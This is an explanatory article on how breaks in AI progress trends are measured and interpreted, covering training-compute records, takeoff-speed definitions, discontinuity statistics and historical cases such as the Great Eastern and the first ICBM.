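# Breaks in AI trends caused by shifts in research attention

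## Trend breaks, research attention and takeoff speed

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) with charts that plot a single number over time, such as the computing power that went into a system or its score on a test. On a logarithmic scale, many of these charts stay close to a straight line for years, and forecasters extend the line to estimate what comes next. Occasionally the trend breaks, meaning that the line jumps upward or changes slope. Some breaks coincide with a shift in research attention, when the people and money behind the largest projects move from one kind of problem to another. Forecasters disagree about what such a break implies for the future, especially for takeoff speed, which is how fast AI might go from roughly human-level ability to far greater ability.

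The standard puzzle concerns the computing power used to train AI systems. Between 2012 and 2020, the systems that set records on this measure came first from vision, then from games, then from language. The period began in 2012 with AlexNet, a program that classified photographs. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) traces a new trend of far larger training runs to late 2015 and AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. By 2020 the record belonged to GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. Earlier analyses estimated that the record doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, but that its doubling time was more than two years between 2018 and 2020. GPT-3 needed only 1.5 times the computing power of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program three years older. Because building a Go program and building a language model are different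 undertakings, the apparent slowdown could simply reflect the largest budgets moving to a different problem.

### Breaks, fields and measures

A break is any departure of a series from its earlier trend, such as the stall after AlphaGo Zero. A break in which progress arrives all at once is a jump, which many sources call a "discontinuity". Its size is the number of years that the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. The rating of the best chess programs jumped in 2007 by a little over five years of progress, according to *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI. The group's *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of cases from shipbuilding to superconductors, counts a jump as moderate from ten years and as large from a hundred. The group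 excludes the moment when a measure first rises above zero, because every measure has such a moment and its size in years of previous progress would be infinite.

A kink is a change in a trend's slope without a jump in its level. Training compute had one around 2010, when its doubling time fell from about 21 months to about six. Sevilla and colleagues saw no noticeable jump at the changeover. Jumps and changes in slope often occur together. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts jumped in 1987 by 140 years' worth of progress, and AI Impacts found that it then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41 before the jump. If the old rate resumes after a jump, a forecast made before the jump is off by a fixed number of years, whereas the error keeps growing after a kink.

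A field is an area of AI work such as vision, games or language (many sources say "domain"). Sevilla and colleagues sort their systems into those three and a fourth group for everything else, including speech, driving and robotics. The boundaries between fields are partly a matter of judgement, and they suspect that different games may be different fields.

Research attention means the researchers, money and computing power that people direct at a field or task. By rough estimates, AlphaGo Zero cost $35 million to train and GPT-3 cost $4.6 million, so the Go project drew far more attention, measured in money, than the language project that later overtook it in computing power. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that publicity might have justified the expense of the Go program, while OpenAI could recover some of its costs by selling access to GPT-3.

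Two kinds of measure recur below. The first is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) needed to train a model. The largest models of early 2022 needed close to 10<sup>24</sup>. Training compute is an input, so a high figure does not guarantee a good system. But analysts can use it to compare systems that share no test, such as an image classifier and a Go player, because both took arithmetic to train.

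A capability index measures results instead. It is a single score for a model, which analysts estimate from the model's performance on many benchmarks, the standard tests of the trade. In Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from a research institute that tracks the industry, the best score on one such index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. (Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer.)

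### What takeoff speed means

Forecasters use "takeoff speed" for at least three quantities, and the same future can be fast by one measure and slow by another.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined slow takeoff in terms of world economic growth. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) in effect calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The four-year period has to end before the one-year period begins. Otherwise almost any future would count as slow, because four years of growth that include a one-year doubling amount to at least a doubling themselves. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, or just under 3% growth a year. A four-year doubling requires about 19% growth a year, and a one-year doubling requires 100%.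 Even in a slow takeoff, the economy would therefore grow more than six times as fast as it does today.

Christiano expects a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of any technology is easier to devise than the technology itself. Somebody should therefore build a slightly worse AI first, and that AI would already transform the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a far more abrupt change, rejects this inference. Past trends count as evidence because the premise is about technology in general. Astral Codex Ten illustrates it with British economic output, which followed a smooth exponential curve through the Industrial Revolution. A jump in some measure of AI would be an indirect counterexample, a case in which the slightly worse version did not come first. It would be indirect because a test score can leap while the economy barely moves. Tom Davidson, in a report on takeoff speeds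 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, raises this difficulty for economic definitions in general, since bottlenecks might delay the effect of even explosive progress on output.

AI Impacts instead asks whether a single advance will push some measure of AI far above its trend around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual ability. The group is interested because a large jump would make it easier for one party to gain a decisive advantage, or for the release of a single system to be the event that matters, and arguably neither can happen without such a jump. This definition of a jump concerns the shape of the curve and doesn't specify how long the rise takes. If AI systems improved their successors in a feedback loop, each step might be only a little faster than the one before. AI Impacts notes that this would not strictly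 be a jump, although people living through it could find it hard to see the difference.

Past breaks are more directly relevant to this definition than to Christiano's. If jumps are rare in technology, a forecaster should start by assuming that one in AI is unlikely and revise that estimate only for good reasons. AI Impacts gathered its historical cases to provide this starting estimate. The group thinks the base rate is extremely low and has found no convincing argument that AGI is an exception, though it considers the question open.

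The remaining definition is the time between two levels of capability. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the interval runs from human-level AI to superintelligence. Davidson starts earlier, with AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, and stops at 100%. He weights each task by its economic value in 2020, and "readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary adjustments within a year. He concedes that 20% is fairly arbitrary, but he rejects 5% because AI could reach it through a few isolated successes, such as automated driving, which would then be mistaken for general progress.

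*AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, measures takeoff from the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a project to build AGI. The group's 2026 update described this threshold as the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The measurement ends at superintelligence, an AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional.

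The same forecast can give different takeoff lengths, depending on the endpoints chosen. Davidson defines takeoff as the period from 20% to full automation, and his best guess is that it will last about three years. His best guess for the time from full automation to superintelligence, which is takeoff by Bostrom's definition, is less than one year.

These definitions depend on the slope of a trend, so kinks matter as well as jumps. Davidson's simplest calculation divides the gap in "effective compute" between the two levels of AI by the yearly growth of effective compute in the largest training run. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. He puts the gap at four orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000, though anything from one order to eight seems plausible to him. Growth of about half an order of magnitude a year then gives eight years. (His fuller model gives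 a shorter figure because AI itself speeds up the research.) A lasting kink in the growth of compute would change the growth rate, and so the estimate. The AI Futures Project also extrapolates a trend, the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete, to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, but it grants that benchmark trends sometimes break.

### Three explanations of a break

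On any of these definitions, a break's value as evidence about takeoff depends on its cause. AI Impacts considers AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that some people regard as a jump in the ability to play a variety of games with one system. The group would count such a jump as a reason to expect more jumps near AGI only if the measure had been "a focus of some prior effort". If hardly anyone had tried to build one program for many games, the first serious attempt could beat the record by a wide margin without revealing much about AI.

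The least dramatic possibility is a composition effect. A combined series pools systems or scores from several fields, so its trend can change when different fields enter it or a different field takes the lead. This is a clear risk in a record series, a combined series that keeps only the highest value so far, because each new point may come from a different field. If a fast-growing field overtakes a slower one, the record bends upward on that date, even though neither field has changed pace. The series can also jump if analysts add a field whose systems were already larger than any in it.

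A break can also be real within a field and simply reflect more resources going into it. A company that spends ten times the usual sum on a training run causes an immediate jump in its field's trend. Sevilla and colleagues favour this kind of explanation for the very large models that began with AlphaGo, citing "a drastic departure in funding", while the trend for models of ordinary size continued as before. Neglected fields can also speed up through catch-up growth. A field that starts far below the overall frontier can borrow methods and hardware from more advanced fields, then slows once it reaches the frontier.

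Finally, AI capability might jump without a jump in research effort, perhaps through a single powerful insight. AI Impacts discusses the idea that intelligence rests on one simple algorithm, which researchers might find in a few steps, each producing an enormous amount of progress. The group finds this argument weak at present, because people have invented many simple things before and large jumps have remained rare. An unexplained capability jump would be most informative in a crowded field, where many well-funded groups already compete to improve the same measure and have presumably made the easy gains.

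These explanations part company over the within-field trend, the trend of a measure inside one field.

| | Composition effect | More effort in one field | Capability jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-field trends | All continue at their old rates | The favoured field jumps or bends; the others continue | At least one field breaks, and several may break together if the new method is general |
| Research attention | No field needs to gain any at the time of the break | Rises in the favoured field before or during the break | Stays on its earlier path until the break |
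| Afterwards | The combined series follows the new leader's trend | Growth slows when the field catches up or budgets stop rising | Attention may rise in response |

Training compute is a form of research attention, so a jump in compute is by definition a jump in effort and cannot alone show a jump in capability. Only a measure of performance, such as a benchmark score or a capability index, can show that capability grew faster than effort. Even with such a measure, it can be hard to tell whether the capability jump or the increase in spending came first, because impressive results attract money and a chart may have only one spending figure per year.

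The explanations can also be true together. When a company moves its largest budget to language, growth in language speeds up, and language may also take over the record. In that case, one decision changes both the trend within language and the mix of fields in the combined series. Not every field has a steady trend to check against. Sevilla and colleagues could find no consistent trend in games, perhaps because the data are sparse, because each game is a field of its own, or because researchers never pushed games forward as systematically as they did vision and language.

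## How discontinuities are measured

Researchers need to establish that a series has a break before they can explain it. AI Impacts compares each new data point with the previous trend and expresses the difference in years. Economists more often fit lines with and without a break to the whole series, then check whether the break improves the fit by more than chance is likely to. Epoch AI has applied a version of this second approach to training compute. Both approaches involve choices that can create or remove a jump.

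### Years ahead of the trend

AI Impacts starts by choosing a metric, and even a simple invention can be measured in many ways. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists eight metrics for the cotton gin, a machine that removes seeds from cotton, including the amount of cotton one worker gins in a day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth, and the number of injuries. The result can depend on which metric is chosen. AI Impacts estimates that nuclear weapons put the energy released per unit of weight about 7,000 years ahead of trend, but it found no clear sign that they made explosions cheaper.

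The researchers then estimate the past rate of progress at each data point. They pick a stretch of earlier data that seems to follow a single trend, which they treat as linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else. They divide the progress between the first and last points of the stretch by the time between them, instead of fitting a line through all the points. If progress speeds up, they keep the old rate until they see two jumps in a row. They can therefore record a kink, where the trend becomes steeper, as one or two jumps.

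The last step converts the surprise into years:

*jump = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly rate − years since the last value*

Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and the past rate was 2 units a year. A new machine now reaches 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the researchers do the same calculation with logarithms. Because they subtract the time that has passed, catching up to the old trend after a long stall doesn't count as a jump. For example, if a century without progress is followed by a century's worth of progress at once, the jump is zero.

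Dividing by the past rate makes the same jump look longer in a slow trend than in a fast one. If the old rate had been 20 units a year, the same machine would have been only five years ahead. Training compute for AI has doubled about every six months since 2010, so a system ten years ahead of that trend would need about a million times the expected computing power. Because AI trends are so steep, a jump of one or two years could matter a great deal and still fall far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. The group found that AlexNet was not a ten-year jump in image recognition, but this is weak evidence, both because the threshold is so high and because the earlier trend consisted of only two years of contest results.

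Many of the jumps this arithmetic produces are unremarkable because the earlier trend was too short, sparse or noisy to support a firm expectation. Researchers therefore judge whether each jump is "robust", meaning a clear departure from an established trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) gives examples. The tallest human structures took seven thousand years to grow from 5 to 13 metres, and then the Pyramid of Djoser reached 62.5 metres, a jump Grace counts as robust. The next record, the Meidum Pyramid, was also more than a century ahead by the formula, but Grace does not count it because the trend was unclear after Djoser. Grace also does not count book production as robust, because its data points are 50 or 100 years apart, so a point a century ahead of the best guess is not very surprising.

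AI Impacts applied the method to 38 trends. Twenty had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had one of a century or more. In total the group counted 88 jumps, which it traced to 63 events. Only 20 of the 88 were robust, and 14 of those were worth at least a century. Ten events produced these 14, since one event can move several related metrics:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
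- the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- the first nuclear weapons
- the Paris Gun, which shelled Paris from 75 miles away in the First World War
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile
- the superconductor of 1987

On average, large robust jumps make up only 1.4% of the new data points in a trend but 14% of its total progress. Grace noticed that 15 of the 38 trends changed pace sharply at some point, and that in 14 of those 15 at least one change coincided with a jump. If that pattern is real, a jump is a sign that more fast progress is coming. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, and the method may produce part of the pattern because it scores the first fast points of a new trend as jumps.

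### The *Great Eastern* and the choice of curve

The measured size of a discontinuity can depend heavily on the trend that an analyst fits to past data, as the *Great Eastern* shows. This iron passenger ship dates from 1858 and had roughly six times the volume of its largest rival. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) compares it with the Royal Navy's largest battleships because no long series exists for ships in general. The comparison seems fair, since the world's largest ship three years earlier was only about 4% bigger than the biggest battleship. If battleship size was growing exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead of trend in tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity, and 407 years ahead in weight.

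But the battleships also fit a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever faster and becomes infinite at a definite date. Dividing 1 by the cube of each record tonnage gives a roughly straight line that reaches zero in about 1869. On this curve, ships of every size would have appeared by then, so a ship launched in 1858 could be at most 11 years early. The *Great Eastern*'s lead shrinks from about 400 years to 11 or 13, depending on whether one measures tonnage or weight. The Royal Navy's own jumps, eleven in tonnage and six in weight, all drop below ten years.

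Both curves have problems as baselines. The hyperbola cannot have held for long, because it predicts infinitely large ships by a fixed date, and near that date no ship can be many years ahead of it. Battleships jumped ahead of the exponential by ten years or more on eleven occasions, which suggests that it described their growth poorly.

Another way to measure a discontinuity is by how long others take to catch up. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, does this for the length of the *Great Eastern*. No longer passenger ship appeared until 1899, so its lead lasted 41 years. This measure requires no curve, but it is available only in hindsight. It also depends on the choices of later shipbuilders, who may have had little reason to hurry because the *Great Eastern* lost money. AI Impacts attributes the ship's size to a mix of technical innovation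 and poor financial decisions. Even an undisputed discontinuity may therefore result as much from a willingness to spend as from a new ability.

The measured size of a jump depends on the chart's scale as well as the curve. Sempere also studied the record time for a trip around the Earth and calculated each jump twice, once in days saved and once on a logarithmic scale, where every halving of the time counts equally. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of trend when measured in days and 27.5 years ahead on the logarithmic scale. For land speed records, the analyst also has to decide whether to fit one trend or several.

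| Record | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| Ship tonnage, *Great Eastern*, 1858 | 416 years (exponential trend) | 11 years (hyperbolic trend) |
| Battleship tonnage, HMS *Warrior*, 1860 | 77 years (exponential trend) | 9 years (hyperbolic trend) |
| Trip around the Earth by liner and train, 1870 | 740 years (days) | 1,986 years (logarithm) |
| Trip around the Earth by aircraft, 1931 | 11 years (days) | 40.5 years (logarithm) |
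| Trip around the Earth by spacecraft, 1961 | 1 year (days) | 27.5 years (logarithm) |
| Land speed | No jump over 10 years (one linear trend) | 12, 13, 25 and 13 years (several linear trends) |

Forecasters of AI face the same choice. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fits an exponential curve to its measure of what AI systems can do. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) instead fits S-shaped curves, with separate components for base models and reasoning. That fit implies a plateau unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning. If capability kept growing at METR's rate, the growth would count as a break from the S-shaped fit but not from METR's.

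### How common jumps are

AI Impacts found a large robust jump in 12 of its 38 trends, or 32%. The group looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so this share doesn't represent all technologies. It gathered about 90 suggestions from Facebook, the question site Quora, a bounty on its own website, and image searches for abrupt graphs, then pursued those that looked promising and had usable data. AI Impacts therefore offers its figures as a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur in similar trends.

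Sempere made a separate estimate using Wikipedia's history of technology, a list that nobody had compiled with jumps in mind. After reading briefly about 50 technologies on the list, Sempere judged that 19 had undergone a jump, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the jumps seemed big, which gives a base rate of 24% for big jumps. To compare this with AI Impacts' stricter category, Sempere guessed that a third of the 12 would prove large and robust on closer study, leaving four of the 50, or 8%.

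Eight technologies on the list allow a small check of the one-third guess, because AI Impacts had already measured them. Sempere considered seven of them to be plausible cases of a big jump, and AI Impacts had found large robust jumps in three. Using three out of seven instead of one third would raise the estimate from 8% to about 10%, though with so few cases the difference means little.

The two projects also differ in that AI Impacts counts metrics, whereas Sempere counts whole technologies. A technology as broad as robotics contains many metrics that might jump. Sempere's method covers cases that lack good data, such as the printing press, which AI Impacts could not confirm as a robust jump because its records were too patchy. But the method relies heavily on one person's impressions, and Sempere suspects that an interest in jumps might lead to seeing too many. Sempere raised the probability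 of a large robust jump in AI to about 30%, partly because GPT-3 might have been one for language models, but admitted that the adjustment had no principled basis.

### Testing whether a line has broken

Break tests compare fitted lines instead of relying on the researcher's eye. On a logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth is a straight line, described by two numbers, its level and its slope. A kinked line needs two more, the date of the kink and the change in slope. A broken line can also jump at that date, so it needs a third extra number for the size of the jump. Because of these extra numbers, a kinked line always fits at least as well as a straight one, and a broken line at least as well as a kinked one. The analyst therefore has to decide whether the fit improves enough to justify them.

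The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) answers this by adding a penalty for each number in the model. With normally distributed errors, it is

*BIC = n ln(S/n) + p ln n*

where *n* is the number of data points, *S* is the sum of the squared errors, and *p* is the number of fitted parameters. The model with the lowest BIC wins. With 100 data points, a kink has to reduce the squared errors by about 9% to justify itself, and a break with a jump has to reduce them by about 13%.

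Epoch AI combined the BIC with two other checks in a 2024 study of training compute. It tried many possible break dates and kept the one with the lowest BIC, excluding dates that would leave fewer than ten systems on either side. For cross-validation, it divided the data into ten parts, fitted each model to nine of them, measured how well the model predicted the tenth, and repeated this for every part. A model whose break only fits noise should predict the held-out points badly. Finally, Epoch AI used a bootstrap, drawing 1,000 random samples from its data and counting how often each model came out best.

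These checks can disagree. For Google DeepMind's largest models, a broken line had a much lower BIC than a straight one (152.5 against 186.2) but made slightly worse predictions in cross-validation, so Epoch AI kept the straight line. The result can also depend on a few unusual systems, as it did on two versions of AlphaGo in Epoch AI's data on the largest training runs.

An older procedure, the Chow test, applies when the analyst has a particular date in mind. The economist Gregory Chow proposed it in 1960. As Bruce Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, sets it out, the analyst fits one line to the whole series and then separate lines before and after the date, and calculates

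*F = [(S<sub>0</sub> − S<sub>1</sub>) / k] ÷ [S<sub>1</sub> / (n − m)]*

Here *S<sub>0</sub>* is the squared error of the single line and *S<sub>1</sub>* is the combined squared error of the two lines. For straight lines, *k* is 2, because the level and slope may both change, and *m* is 4, the number of parameters in the two lines. A large *F* means the split removes more error than chance would explain. Researchers usually set the threshold so that *F* would exceed it only 5% of the time in a series without a break.

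That 5% holds only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the data. In practice, people look at the chart first and test the date where it seems to bend. In *Searching for a Break in GNP* (1988), the economist Lawrence Christiano (not the Paul Christiano of the takeoff debate) simulated 1,000 histories of American output, each 158 quarters long and none containing a break. When he picked the date with the largest *F* in each history and applied the usual 5% threshold, he found a false break in 98% of them.

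Part of the error arose because the textbook threshold was too low for this kind of data, even when the date was fixed in advance. After Christiano corrected for that, the false alarm rate was still 65%. Restricting the search to the six years from 1973 to 1978 reduced it to about 20%, still four times the nominal rate. In the real data, the largest *F* was 6.14, for early 1950. Without a break, the chance of a value that high would be 0.5% for a date chosen in advance, but over 40% for a search across all dates.

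An analyst who tests for a break in AI progress at AlphaGo has usually already seen AlphaGo stand out on the chart, and choosing the date this way makes a standard test too likely to find a break. A date can also be wrong even if it marks a famous event. Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, warn that a significant result at a chosen date may reflect a change that happened at some other date.

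The standard remedy is to compute *F* for every candidate date, take the largest value, and compare it with a threshold calculated for the largest of many values rather than for a single one. Boldea and Hall recommend always deriving that threshold from a bootstrap. The analyst fits a line without a break, scrambles the leftover errors, adds them back to the line, and finds the largest *F* in the resulting artificial series. Several hundred repetitions show how large *F* tends to get when there is no break. In Hansen's example from American output, the probability of such a strong result without a break was 0.8% by the standard formula but 10.6% by the bootstrap, which is not statistically significant.

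This differs from Epoch AI's bootstrap, despite the shared name. Epoch AI resampled its actual data, which shows whether a result depends on a handful of systems. Resampling does not show how often the same procedure would find a break in a series without one, because an accidental bend in the data tends to reappear in the resamples.

Tests for breaks are especially likely to mislead when each value in a series builds on the last. Nunes, Newbold and Kuan (1996), in *Spurious number of breaks*, showed that the BIC finds far too many breaks in a series that wanders at random and never returns to a fixed trend. Bai (1998), in *A Note on Spurious Break*, proved that when a regression's errors wander in this way, the estimated break tends to fall near the middle of the sample even if no break exists. A series of records behaves somewhat like this, because one outsized system keeps every later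 value high until another system beats it.

Break tests are also weakest near the end of a series, where forecasters need them most. Hansen recommends searching only the middle 70% of the sample, because a line fitted to a few points at either end is unreliable. In an evenly spaced series from the start of 2010 to the start of 2025, that excludes any break after October 2022. Dating a break is difficult even in the middle of the sample. For the possible break in American output, one method gave a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982, and another gave an interval from 1981 to 2011. Tying a break to a shift in research attention requires a much more precise date.

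### Series that mix fields

AI Impacts' calculation assumes that the new point and the old ones belong to the same trend. When a different technology takes the record, as aircraft did from ships for crossing the Atlantic, the formula divides the new technology's lead by the old one's rate of progress, and the resulting number of years describes neither technology. A break test similarly assumes that the points scatter around the line for reasons unrelated to the date. If language models gradually replace game-playing programs in the sample, the replacement itself can bend the fitted line. The test then correctly detects a break in the combined series, but the break is a composition effect.

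Stricter thresholds and longer series do not solve this problem, because both methods use only dates and values. A trend can break because one steadily improving field overtakes another, or because a single field suddenly speeds up. If the two cases produce the same values on the same dates, every calculation described above gives the same result.

A shift in research attention can also change the trend in a capability index. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They gave each model one number for ability and each benchmark one number for difficulty, and assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between the two. They grant that one number cannot capture everything a model can do. Several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images,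 while Google's Gemini models beat the predictions on the image benchmark. If developers shifted their effort towards coding and the index contained many coding tests, the index could accelerate while progress on other tasks continued as before.

The data don't include each system's field. An analyst who adds it can fit a separate trend line to each field, test each line for a break, and compare the date of any break with records of spending and staffing.

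Splitting the series by field leaves less data for each test and requires more tests. Under Epoch AI's rule of at least ten systems on each side of a break, a field needs at least 20 systems before anyone can test it. More tests also produce more false alarms. With four independent fields and a 5% threshold for each, the chance of finding at least one spurious break is about 19%. The usual correction, which Boldea and Hall recommend when an analyst tests for several breaks in turn, is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. That would lower the threshold to 1.25% for each field, so detecting a real break would require either a larger break or more data.

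## How a change of leading field breaks a combined trend

A combined series can break even if every field in it improves at a constant rate. The kind of break depends on how the analyst combines the fields. Record series are the simplest case, and analysts still publish them. For example, Dror Poleg's chart *Frontier training compute*, with data up to August 2026, plots the highest training compute that any notable model had reached by each month.

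### The maximum over fields

Suppose that each field follows a straight, rising line on a logarithmic scale, and that every field has systems from the start. The record at any moment is then the highest of the lines:

*R(t) = the largest value of a<sub>i</sub> + b<sub>i</sub>t over all fields i*

Here *a<sub>i</sub>* is the starting value of field *i* and *b<sub>i</sub>* is its yearly growth, both in powers of ten. While one field leads, the record grows at that field's rate. Another field can overtake it only by growing faster, so each change of leader makes the record steeper. The maximum of any set of straight lines is convex, meaning that its slope never falls.

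Under these assumptions the record can't jump, because two lines have the same value where they cross, and it can't slow down, because each new leader grows faster than the one it overtakes. A field that loses the lead therefore never regains it, so four fields can produce at most three kinks, all upward. Grace gives altitude as an example. If the record for rockets starts lower than the record for everything else but rises faster, the overall record has a kink when rockets take the lead.

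The record can jump or slow down only if one of the assumptions fails. It jumps if a new field's first system exceeds it, or if an existing field jumps, though the latter is a real break within that field. It slows if a field enters above it and then grows slowly, or if the leading field itself slows. If the leading field stops producing larger systems, the record stays flat until another field reaches it. One steady field overtaking another therefore could not have caused the stall after AlphaGo Zero.

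A straight line on a log scale is a reasonable starting point. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) reviews evidence that individual technologies improve exponentially over the long term, each at its own rate. Over short periods, progress can look like an S-curve, but the levelling off doesn't last. This evidence concerns the best performance across a whole technology, not within one company or one generation of products. Each straight line therefore also tracks record performance, and may combine several narrower trends.

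A combined series can look smooth while the technologies inside it stall one after another, as happened with particle accelerators. Since 1930, physicists have raised accelerator energy through a succession of designs, each of which improved exponentially until it reached a ceiling and another took over. Ekers (2010) points out in *Big and Small* that the overall curve is also exponential, with a ten-billion-fold increase in 60 years. AI Impacts found no jump in accelerator energy equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate.

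The futurist Ray Kurzweil extended this pattern to technology in general. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), he accepts that each technology levels off but holds that a "cascade of S-curves" keeps overall progress exponential. But the combined trend stays exponential only if a successor arrives at about the time the old technology reaches its ceiling, and then grows at about the right rate. Derek de Solla Price, who studied the growth of science, listed other possibilities, which Ekers repeats: progress may become chaotic, or the area of research may die out. Because areas that die out are forgotten, the surviving examples probably overstate how reliably successors arrive.

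### A worked example

Three imaginary fields are enough to produce a jump, a slowdown and an acceleration. Values are in powers of ten, so 21 means 10<sup>21</sup> operations, and *t* is time in years.

- Field A is 17 + 0.6*t*, which means that it doubles about every six months.
- Field B has no systems until *t* = 4. It then enters at 21 and grows by 0.2 a year.
- Field C is 15 + 1.0*t*, so it grows tenfold every year.

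| Year | A | B | C | Record | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.0 | – | 15.0 | 17.0 | A |
| 2 | 18.2 | – | 17.0 | 18.2 | A |
| Just before 4 | 19.4 | – | 19.0 | 19.4 | A |
| 4 | 19.4 | 21.0 | 19.0 | 21.0 | B |
| 5 | 20.0 | 21.2 | 20.0 | 21.2 | B |
| 6.5 | 20.9 | 21.5 | 21.5 | 21.5 | B and C |
| 8 | 21.8 | 21.8 | 23.0 | 23.0 | C |

When B enters, the record jumps by 1.6, a factor of 40, which is about 2.7 years of progress at A's rate of 0.6 a year. The record then slows to 0.2 a year until C passes B at *t* = 6.5, after which it grows by 1.0 a year, although no field's own slope has changed.

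Forecasts based on the record alone are badly wrong here. Suppose a forecaster at *t* = 4 starts from the new record of 21 and assumes the old growth of 0.6 a year. The forecast for *t* = 6.5 is 22.5, which is ten times too high. Another forecaster, at *t* = 6, extends the previous two years of slow growth to *t* = 10 and gets 22.2, but the record reaches 25, about 600 times higher. Charting C separately would have given the right answer, because C had been growing steadily below the record.

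B's entry, which caused the jump at *t* = 4, had no effect on the record after *t* = 6.5. Without B, the record would have passed from A to C at *t* = 5 and still reached 23 at *t* = 8. Someone who saw only the record might wrongly conclude that the jump set off the acceleration at *t* = 6.5.

C's rise to the lead needs no further explanation, since its earlier points predict both the date of the kink and the new slope. B's entry is harder to explain, because B has no earlier points and starts at 40 times the record. Perhaps somebody spent far more on B than anyone had spent on A. In that case a shift in research attention caused the jump, and calling it a composition effect explains little. Or developers might have been improving B's systems for years before any of them qualified for the series. Something like this happened twice in the records for crossing the Atlantic.

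### Aircraft and missiles across the Atlantic

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (2019) tracks the record speed for crossing the Atlantic by any vehicle. Ships held the record until 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber nonstop from Newfoundland to Ireland. They averaged 106 knots, about four times the liners' 1909 record of about 26 knots. AI Impacts calculates that this jump equaled 351 years of progress at the previous rate, which implies that ships had been gaining only about 0.2 knots a year.

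Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, when the Wright Flyer reached about 30 miles an hour, or 26 knots. Grace estimates that if the Flyer could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Even that estimate favors the Flyer, because it compares an aircraft's top speed with a ship's average over thousands of miles. But the earliest aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and a non-stop crossing takes about 1,600 miles. Gains in speed therefore had no effect on the transatlantic record for 16 years, until aircraft could fly that far and all the gains entered the record at once.

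The records for aircraft alone support this account. AI Impacts found only one jump of more than ten years of progress in airspeed records between 1903 and 1976, in 1956. Before then, the record had risen by an average of 16 miles an hour each year. At that rate, the 80-knot gap between the liners and the bomber equals about six years of progress, not 351.

Attention may still have affected the date. The *Daily Mail* had offered a large cash prize for the flight, and several teams prepared to compete for it once the First World War ended. Other aviators had crossed in stages a few weeks earlier, with one hop covering more than half the ocean, so aircraft could already fly nearly far enough. Without the prize, the first non-stop flight might have come somewhat later, and the jump might have been larger because aircraft would have kept getting faster in the meantime.

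Ships, and later aircraft, were the fastest way to send a weapon across the Atlantic until August 1957, when the Soviet Union successfully tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* gives the missile's speed as about 10,000 knots, compared with 288 for the previous record, which an airliner had held since 1945. The jump equaled roughly 500 years of progress at the earlier rate.

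The missile's exact speed is uncertain, but simple physics rules out a small jump. A ballistic missile coasts without power for most of its flight, so its engines must give it enough speed at the start to carry it the whole way. If one ignores air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, the best launch angle is 45 degrees, and

*range = 2u² ÷ g*

where *u* is the horizontal speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A range of 1,600 miles requires about 7,000 knots. To keep the jump below 100 years, the missile would have had to travel at less than 2,314 knots. As AI Impacts points out, it would then have come down within 300 kilometres.

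Grace argues that a forecaster who followed both rocket and aircraft speeds could plausibly have predicted this jump. Rockets were gaining speed faster than aircraft, and the speed they needed to cross an ocean was far above the aircraft record, so delivery speed could be expected to jump once rockets had the range. If rockets had improved only as fast as aircraft, the jump might not have happened, because aircraft could have become equally fast by the time a rocket could make the crossing.

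The argument is convincing about the size of the jump, because the minimum speed follows from physics known long before 1957. There were also early signs that rockets were worth watching. According to AI Impacts, German V-2 rockets reached an altitude of 85 kilometres in 1942 and about 175 in 1944, while the previous record, set with a gun, was 42.

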